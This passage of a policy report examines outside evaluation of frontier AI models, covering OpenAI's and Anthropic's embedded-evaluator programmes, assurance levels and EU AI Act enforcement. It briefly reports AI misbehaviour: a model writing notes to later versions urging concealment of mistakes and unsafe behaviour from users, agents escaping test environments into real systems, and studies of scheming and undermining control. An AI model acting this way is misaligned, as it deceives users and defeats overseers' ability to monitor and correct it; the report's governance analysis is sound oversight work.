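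Tlaie and Farrell argue that looking inside a model can reveal harmful abilities regardless of how a company deploys it. If that worked reliably, it would help evaluators assess models that recognise when they are being tested. But many of the studies they cite concern gender bias, invented facts or hidden triggers, and none of these measures hacking ability. Retraining the model is a more immediately useful test. If a few days of retraining restored a skill that the model had refused to use, the evaluator would know that its refusals offer little protection once someone has the weights.

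A company's training and incident records can show behaviour that a test of the finished model would miss. OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes to later versions of itself that recommended concealing mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider with access to the training records could have found this without waiting for OpenAI to disclose it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was only one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. An evaluator with access to the incident files could check that number.

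Secrets can also leak from the evaluator to the developer. A developer that saw the solution to a range such as Zero Energy could train a model on it, even by accident, and make later results worthless. Google DeepMind staff have described a way to run tests so that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and government evaluations, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It would be especially useful to an institute whose tests draw on secret intelligence about real attacks.

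### How much an evaluator takes on trust

Two evaluators may both call a model's safeguards effective, even though one has read the company's summary and the other has examined its logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such reports apart. The levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible in January 2026? | Recommendation |
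|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says; the findings mainly concern one system | Yes, as the best of current practice | Starting point for the most advanced AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says; the auditor sees more non-public information and considers risks across the company | Within reach | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Less again, but the auditor still can't rule out serious deception | No | Research, then early pilots |
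| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a deception large enough to matter | No | Research, then later pilots |

An AAL-1 auditor might attack a model's cyber classifiers and accept the company's description of who can use the model without those classifiers. At AAL-2, the auditor would look for evidence of who has that access and ask staff how they grant it. The scale combines an audit's depth and breadth, so a low level doesn't necessarily mean a weak test. AISI's 12 successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy are very good evidence of what that model can do, but they reveal almost nothing about OpenAI as a company.

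Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, governance records and staff, in proportion to the level of assurance they are aiming for. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team at its own offices, or have an AI system summarise documents that nobody may take away. The second method needs caution, because auditors who rely on the company's own model for the summary would have to trust the system they are examining.

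They also distinguish between readers of a report. The company's board and executives would receive the full text, as would regulators in some cases, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. In the defence-contractor cases, managers could keep an outsider's bad news to themselves. This arrangement would prevent that, as long as someone outside the company receives the full report.

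### The first embedded evaluations

In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. OpenAI tried it on a small scale the following summer. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. They saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose those redactions.

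In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match it. Later that month both companies signed a White House document committing them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This promise was looser, and NPR reported that it also covered Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI.

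OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi quotes the parties' own descriptions of the work:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining human control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
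- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
- Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks judging the tests that OpenAI uses after training to check whether a model behaves as intended. It and OpenAI also plan an eight-week study in early 2027, which would cover how the results affect decisions to release a model.
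- Goodfire will use its tools for analysing the inside of a model to help OpenAI monitor and correct training runs. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

Goodfire's work fits the Frontier Model Forum's description of supplementation, in which outsiders help a developer with its own assessment. It may well make the models safer, but it is only a weak check on OpenAI. METR's assessment is the closest of the four to an independent search, because METR can follow whatever it finds in the run. But OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour. METR had also asked to investigate internal incidents, which the agreed assessment does not cover.

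Apollo's terms show most clearly what evaluators may see. Its team can read relevant code and training data, study the rewards a model received and question intermediate versions of it, but only for the claims, models and periods both sides have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It may not withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) also reports. This promise is valuable, but Apollo can't easily check it, because a document that would embarrass OpenAI may also contain a trade secret, and OpenAI decides which is the reason for withholding it.

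Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. Suppose one employee in twenty knows of a problem. An evaluator who interviews 15 employees at random has about a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of speaking to at least one of them, and with 45 interviews the chance is about 90%. When the company chooses the interviewees, the evaluator can't calculate this chance, because the company may know who is likely to bring the problem up.

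### What Apollo may publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can assess them.

Information from conversations with staff falls under a stricter rule. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Suppose an engineer says a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm what the engineer said, Apollo can't publish it. But Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its findings.

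That last right improves on the summer pilot, because outsiders would at least learn of a refusal. Readers will still have to trust Apollo on some of its conclusions, because they may not see the evidence. Transluce has less freedom in one respect, since it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and outsiders have no other way of examining those models.

### Does this amount to an employee's access?

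OpenAI says it is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and notes that evaluators may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company also says its rules balance access with the need for security and confidentiality. CNA reported that developers fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, which gives them a commercial reason for this caution.

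Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scope of the work and said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms, arguing that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. All three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI apparently dismissed them on the grounds that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. When he asked colleagues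 why there was anything to negotiate after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer, thezvi reports.

Former employees in a dispute with the company are not neutral witnesses, but the parties' own announcements support the former employees' main point. They describe short projects with agreed limits and a list of approved staff, which is not how an employee works. OpenAI's argument about missing standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more two months earlier. OpenAI now says the programme supports its commitments under the White House document, and thezvi finds this plausible but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

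The November projects also concern alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring, not cyber misuse. They may help prevent another Hugging Face attack, because an agent that breaks out of a test is misbehaving and a good monitor should catch it, but they will not show whether a criminal could use GPT-6 Astra to attack a hospital. An embedded cyber evaluator would need to see how often the classifiers miss dangerous requests and who has the version with weaker safeguards. Such an evaluator could also have repeated AISI's jailbreak on the final configuration of GPT-5.5 to find out whether it still worked, which AISI had to leave open.

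### Anthropic's arrangements

By early October 2026, Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic says that evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Separately, METR was investigating how Claude models had got from test environments into real systems.

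Anthropic describes broader access than OpenAI's terms give Apollo, but it is describing what it intends to do. It acknowledged that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. Outsiders can't compare the two programmes fairly until Accenture publishes its terms or a report. Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint business group in December 2025, so even complete access would leave doubts about how Accenture uses what it sees.

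### Conditions that evaluators have proposed

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published an open letter six days after Altman's promise. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, defines "employee-like" more exactly. It calls for evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. It makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and protecting that data is one of the better reasons to restrict access to Slack.

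The AI Office is collecting views on many of the same points. On 27 November it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| Matter | AI Evaluator Forum | OpenAI's terms for Apollo | Question for the AI Office's workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and records | The same as for senior risk staff | Agreed claims, models and periods | Should evaluators see internal models, usage logs and incident records? |
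| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Employees whom OpenAI approves | Covered by the Office's definition, which includes employee-like access to staff |
| Scope | Several evaluators across the main risks | Agreed at the start | How can an evaluator widen the scope, and how should the parties resolve disputes? |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | Conclusions, with evidence subject to redaction | What rights to publish are reasonable? |
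| Redaction | For a limited time, and only for such reasons as security, privacy and intellectual property | For confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | On what grounds may a provider redact or delay, and for how long? |

The time limit in the Forum's redaction rule would be particularly useful in cyber evaluation. A report that describes an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, but the danger usually passes once the developer has fixed the flaw, and the company could then release the redacted passage. A working method of bypassing an open model's safeguards might need to stay secret for much longer, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

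Apollo Research wants third parties to assess whole training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. It argues that testing only the final version will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Apollo specifies more of the technical evidence than the Forum's letter, which covers more of the relationship between the evaluator and the company, such as conflicts of interest and retaliation. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it much of the evidence it asks for, within the agreed limits, but not the free choice of staff that the Forum demands.

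In its announcement, the European Commission's AI Office names Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* and the Forum's letter as models for submissions. It also cites a white paper by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, as an example of the approach. The Office starts from employee-like access over an extended period, so OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots would be at the modest end of what it has in mind. Some of its questions go beyond both the letter and the pilots. It asks whether providers should warn evaluators about new training methods, how to judge an evaluator whose best work is confidential, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. It also asks which systemic risks suit embedded evaluation best, and which systems the method probably could not assess adequately.

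### Why evaluators accept less

Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that fall well short of it. Six weeks of limited access may be better than none, and the follow-on study could be more useful, so the decision wasn't necessarily hypocritical. But it fits what NPR calls a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so an evaluator that refuses one developer's terms has few others to approach, while the developer can choose another evaluator.

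The same imbalance can affect what an evaluator writes. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's standard AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence that the prospect of future access has on present findings. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who writes a favourable report because he fears the company won't invite him back otherwise. Disclosure rules would have trouble catching this, because nobody needs to make a threat or sign anything.

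The Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. A company can still retaliate by not renewing an agreement and giving another reason. A right of access that did not depend on the developer's goodwill would address the problem more directly. The Commission has the legal power to demand access for its own evaluations.

### How EU bodies sought access in 2026

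By May 2026, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the talks had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access. He avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested it. OpenAI, by contrast, had approached the Commission and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

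Regnier welcomed OpenAI's offer and said the same outcome with Anthropic would be "ideal". The Commission had not decided who would use the access, and he named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as candidates. The choice would affect what the EU learned, because ENISA could judge what the model means for the defence of European networks, while the AI Office needs evidence about whether the provider is meeting its legal duties. The American and British governments already had the kind of relationship with OpenAI that the Commission was seeking. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with their institutes.

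The Next Web reported that by September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. That was about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun to apply in August, but the timing alone doesn't show that they led to the access. Nothing in the reports suggests that ENISA can read the companies' records or interview their staff, so its testing is much narrower than embedded evaluation.

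ENISA's access creates another place from which someone could steal or misuse a powerful model. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect any access it received, Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions. A European body that asks for an unprotected model will have to be more specific, because developers can reasonably refuse to send one to a laboratory whose security they can't check.

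## How EU law brings in outside evaluators

In May 2026 the European Commission could examine a model with strong hacking skills only if the developer offered access. Since 2 August it has been able to demand access and fine a provider that refuses. But most outside evaluation under the AI Act begins when a provider hires an evaluator to help it meet its own legal duties.

The AI Office distinguishes between the two arrangements, which are easy to confuse because both use independent experts who might run the same tests. It planned a workshop for July 2026 on the qualifications of evaluators whom providers engage, and the European Commission's invitation excluded the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

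| | Provider-hired evaluation | Commission evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Code of Practice, as a way to meet Article 55 | Article 92 |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The provider | The Commission |
| Usual timing | Before release | Probably after release in most cases |
| Terms of access | Negotiated within the Code's limits | Set by a Commission decision |
| Who acts on the result | The provider, which decides whether to release | The Commission, which can restrict the model |

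### When a provider must bring in an outsider

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which normally means models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must notify the Commission of such a model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act. They must also carry out adversarial tests, which are organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways of misusing the model. These duties still apply if the model is released under an open licence, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But Article 55 does not require providers to use outside testers.

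That expectation comes from the Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires every signatory to assess four named risks, including "cyber offence", the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises Appendix 3.5 as requiring signatories to ensure that "qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk", unless one of two exceptions applies.

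Like the AI Office's criteria, the Code's definition of independence rules out financial, operational or managerial dependence on the provider, but it sets no limit on fees.

Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model named Kestrel. In the company's own tests, Kestrel takes over a simulated network in eight of ten runs, compared with two for its previous model, Heron. The company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts Kestrel on the market, and outside evaluators must take part unless one of the exceptions applies.

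### A similarly safe model

The company may skip the outside evaluation if Kestrel is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It has to compare the two separately for each risk, and three conditions must hold:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
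- The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

Kestrel does not qualify for the exception for cyber offence, because the company has seen that it is much better than Heron at taking over networks. It might still qualify for another risk, such as manipulation, if its abilities there had not changed. The exception therefore spares evaluators from repeating work on models that add little risk, which is sensible when so few people can do the work.

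The test is weak because the company applies it to itself. Heron could be the reference model even if no outsider had ever examined it. Either Heron must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or the company must have completed its own risk assessment of Heron and sent a report to the AI Office. The company must also have no reasonable grounds to think Heron's risks are unacceptable.

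A company that runs only light benchmarks, such as short hacking puzzles, may not learn that its new model does much better on a simulated network. The Code requires a wide safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, but the company sets it.

Small increases could also accumulate. If each of ten successive models were 2% better than the last, and each served as the reference for the next, the tenth would be about 22% better than the original. The AI Office would have to compare the tenth model with the original to notice the increase, because each step would look negligible.

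### A failed search

The other exception applies when evaluators "cannot be secured after reasonable efforts", in the Future of Life Institute's words. Without it, a shortage of evaluators could stop a company from releasing a model that it had otherwise assessed properly.

But the company writes the terms that evaluators accept or refuse. Suppose five organisations are qualified to test Kestrel, and each independently has a 60% chance of declining a reasonable offer. The chance that all five decline is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the company allows only a week for the work and forbids publication, and each organisation's chance of declining rises to 90%, the chance that all five decline is about 59%. To judge whether the company made a reasonable effort to find an evaluator, the AI Office would need to see the offer as well as the refusals.

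### What the evaluator receives

A company that finds an evaluator must give it adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's examples of such access include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Kestrel's evaluator could therefore test what the model can do as well as what the released version will refuse. The Code also expects those who evaluate a model to elicit its abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals could, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

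Appendix 3.5 covers testing before release, while the Code's separate Measure 3.5 covers research on models already on the market. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarly-safe exception applies. They may not train their models on the tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

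These terms give researchers more freedom to publish than the ones Apollo accepted from OpenAI, under which Apollo's evidence can be redacted with no stated time limit. However, they cover a released model and give no right to read training records or incident files. A researcher could use Measure 3.5 to check whether Kestrel's classifiers still have a vulnerability, but not to find out when the company first knew about it.

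### The Model Report

The company sets out its case for releasing Kestrel in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must justify the judgement that the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold, and include all evaluation results that bear on it. For each relevant test, the company must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can reveal a broken tool or a misleading task, but they are too few to show how often the model succeeds.

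Measure 7.4 is the main provision on outside evaluations. The company must supply any available reports from its evaluators and "an explanation of the choice of evaluator based on the qualification criteria". If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify the exception it relied on. Elsewhere in the report, it describes what access the evaluators had and whether their findings influenced the decision to release.

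The company gives the AI Office the evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A confidentiality clause in the contract could therefore keep an embarrassing report from the Office, although the duty to provide all relevant results should still give it the underlying findings. The evaluator, not the company, controls publication.

Suppose Kestrel's evaluator gets past the model's classifiers in two days. The company strengthens them, and the evaluator has no time to try again. The company may still release the model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, because the Code does not give the evaluator a veto. The AI Office does not have to approve the release either. It receives the Model Report by the day Kestrel goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later,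 but the company must still provide an interim report by release day with its reasons for proceeding.

The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. A signatory normally updates the full report for its most capable models at least every six months.

### A provider that has not signed

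A provider outside the Code has no duty under Appendix 3.5 to look for an external evaluator and no duty to write a Model Report in the Code's form. It still has every duty in Article 55 and must show by other means that it has met them. It might do so with internal tests alone, if they satisfy the AI Office.

The Commission says signing the Code brings "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", as quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Departing from the Code doesn't automatically break the law either, but a signatory that skipped the outside evaluation without a valid exception would lose its easiest defence.

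Older models have more time. Those already on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027.

### How the Commission can start its own evaluation

The Commission's powers do not depend on whether a provider has signed. The AI Office usually begins with a request for documents or information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, as the European Commission's *Article 92* sets out. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without first showing that the provider's answers were inadequate. Either way, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

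A warning from the scientific panel is one reason to investigate such a risk. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members can prepare a formal warning, or "qualified alert", on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel (at least 31 people) must support it. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

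For some of its work, the panel can also ask the AI Office to obtain information from a provider, if a third of the members agree. The Office may refuse. If it accepts, only the three members assigned to the task see the answers. This protects trade secrets, but most of the 31 members needed for an alert would be voting on evidence they had not seen.

People outside the panel can also raise concerns. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), employees and contractors of a model's provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. If attackers used Kestrel against a hospital, the hospital could not use the general complaints tool to allege that the model's provider had neglected its duties under Article 55, because the tool does not cover those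 duties. The hospital could still write to the AI Office, but a knowledgeable employee of the provider would probably have better evidence.

### What the Commission may see, and whom it may send

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, contains the practical rules. The European Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and everything the provider's employees can use. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. These terms go well beyond those OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators, although the Commission must keep each request appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

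The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, which helps keep the solutions to simulated attacks secret.

The right to examine a model is separate from the right to search the company. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission may interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Mondaq links interviews and inspections of premises to investigations of AI systems, such as a chatbot that a provider builds on its own model. If the Commission is investigating only the model, it may have to rely more on written questions and technical access. An evaluator embedded in the company could then still learn more than the Commission by talking informally with staff, even with worse access to the model.

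The Commission can evaluate Kestrel with its own staff or appoint independent experts. Under Article 68, the experts must be competent, able to work diligently and objectively, and independent of any AI provider. The Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers any contracts the expert has had with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

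The Commission weighs these contracts when choosing an evaluator, but they are not an automatic bar. For example, if Apollo finishes its four-month project with OpenAI in spring 2027, the contract will still count when the Commission considers Apollo for an evaluation in early 2028, even of another company's model. This discretion is useful because the organisations that know most about testing advanced models often learned it by working with the companies that make them, and a strict ban would leave very few experienced candidates. A lenient reading of the rule, however, would let in the conflicts of interest it is meant to catch.

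The Commission can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a public tender. Before appointing an expert, it must consider their information security. Providers may object to an expert on specific grounds but do not choose a replacement.

### From a test to an order

Suppose criminals use Kestrel to disable several hospitals' computer systems two months after its release. Under the Code, the company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, and other serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The AI Office asks whether anyone retested the strengthened classifiers, and the company gives an incomplete answer.

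The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its tests and safeguards. The Commission then adopts a decision requiring access to Kestrel both as released and without safeguards, and stating the deadline and the fine for refusal. It appoints two experts from the scientific panel, who find that the original method of bypassing the classifiers still works with a small change.

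Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. The company might offer to limit Kestrel's hacking functions to customers it has vetted, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. If this did not work, the Commission could restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or order a recall.

It can act faster when there is an urgent danger of serious damage, for instance by keeping a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. Even then, it needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. In Kestrel's case, the evidence would probably be that the classifiers had failed to reduce large-scale risks, which Article 55 requires the company to do.

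The Commission could also fine the company under Article 101, up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above €500 million of turnover, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation can lead to a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, though each step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

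An order would limit Kestrel's availability only in the EU. Criminals elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital unless the company restricted it everywhere. If the company had published the weights, a recall could not retrieve the copies. Evaluation before release therefore matters more for cyber risk than for a fault that harms only the model's own customers.

### What the Commission has done since 2 August 2026

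The AI Office was adding 38 people as its new powers took effect, Fortune reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' summer break-ins before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The first formal step was a round of information requests in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is probably a few days late. The two accounts also differ on who received which questions. Borak says the whole group received questions on safety, security and training. Mondaq says the 30 or more companies received questions about copyright and training data, and that a separate set on safety went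 to recipients including some of the most advanced developers.

The Commission can use its own powers to check the work of evaluators hired by providers, as its safety questions show. According to Nemko Digital, the questions cover what access companies gave outside evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations. A provider that had ignored its evaluator's warning would have to admit it or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

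In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments. The European Commission said the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Two days later, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies and stressed that the requests were not findings of wrongdoing.

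Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described the Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI about their agents' incidents as an investigation. It also reported a legal dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing, which could decide how early the Commission can step in. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

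If the lawyers are right, a company could keep a very dangerous model for internal use, and the Act would not apply even after an accident. On the official's reading, the Act would apply, but only once the model had got out. Signatories to the Code have committed to assess risks throughout development, which is more than either reading requires.

None of these reports, which run to mid-October, mentions a qualified alert, an evaluation under Article 92, an order to restrict a model or a fine. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission's power to demand access began, so ENISA may not have needed that power for its own tests. Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as he says happened with earlier EU rules on privacy and cybersecurity. Corrective orders would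 suit cyber risk better than fines, since a company can pay a fine and leave the model unchanged.

### Should the provider have the first choice?

In March 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code, the think tank interface published Soder and Oueslati's call for outside assessment by default. They proposed exempting a provider only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final Code set nearly the same rule for signatories, but it added the exception for similarly safe models and remained voluntary.

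Soder and Oueslati point out that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. It also requires yearly outside assessment of very large online platforms, even though their technology is sensitive and their assessors are new to the work. The platforms are the better comparison, because boiler inspectors, unlike AI evaluators, have settled standards to apply. Soder and Oueslati also argue that small companies building on a large provider's model cannot demand certificates from the provider the way a carmaker can from its suppliers. An outside assessment would help these companies only if they could read the result, and the Model Report goes to the AI Office, not to them.

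The opposing arguments differ in strength:

- Cost is a weak objection for large providers. A range such as Zero Energy takes months to build but costs little per run, and an evaluator can use it for several providers' models. The Code also lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports.
- Delay matters more. If major models appear about every 110 days, a four-week search would take up a quarter of the interval. But a provider can search while the model is still in training, so this is mainly a reason to start early. It is harder to make time for a second test after the provider has fixed a problem, which is where Kestrel's evaluation failed.
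- Secrecy is a serious concern. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that having evaluators review one another's work might increase companies' worries about confidentiality. However, the Code allows evaluators after release to work through a remote connection, on the company's premises or on its hardware, and similar arrangements before release would let them test hacking ability without taking away the weights.
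- Scarcity is the best argument for exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also warned that hundreds of models may pass the computing threshold within a few years. Evaluators could not examine all of them closely, and most would probably add little to the risk.

Together these arguments justify exempting models that are no more dangerous than those already examined, but not releasing a model like Kestrel on its provider's assurance alone. Soder and Oueslati's proposal is therefore stronger when applied to the most capable models than when applied to every model above the threshold.

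A rule requiring outside evaluation would still leave open who chooses the evaluator. Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, but expected each provider to work with assessors it trusted. A provider may choose an evaluator for good reasons, such as proven security or experience with the provider's tools, but it may also prefer one that has been easy to satisfy. In Gujarat, factories chose their own auditors, who reported far less pollution than there was, even though they were licensed and had to rotate.

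The Commission can counter this by sending its own experts to repeat some evaluations, as the engineering colleges did with 20% of readings under Gujarat's new rules. Article 92 doesn't provide for random checks, but the power it gives the Commission to investigate systemic risks may be broad enough to cover regular checks of the most capable models. If each model had a 20% chance of a second evaluation, a provider that released three models in a year would face a 49% chance of having at least one re-evaluated. The provider would then have more reason to choose an evaluator whose results a second evaluation would confirm.

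## The evaluation capacity the EU is building

The European Commission would need qualified people and simulated networks to repeat even a fifth of the evaluations that providers commission. It already employs some of these people, has chosen contractors to develop tests, and has announced a separate evaluation body for 2027. A platform for testing AI models as defensive tools is a different project, though it is easy to confuse with that body.

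| | Status in late 2026 | Who uses the results | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | At work | The Commission | Supervise providers and, if necessary, evaluate their models |
| Contractors | Selected | The AI Office | Develop risk models, thresholds and tests, and run evaluations on request |
| EU evaluation capacity | Announced for 2027 | Providers and, through them, the AI Office | Evaluate models and safeguards as an outsider |
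| Testing platform | Planned for the end of 2026 | Organisations that defend networks | Find out how well AI models help defenders |

### The AI Office's own staff

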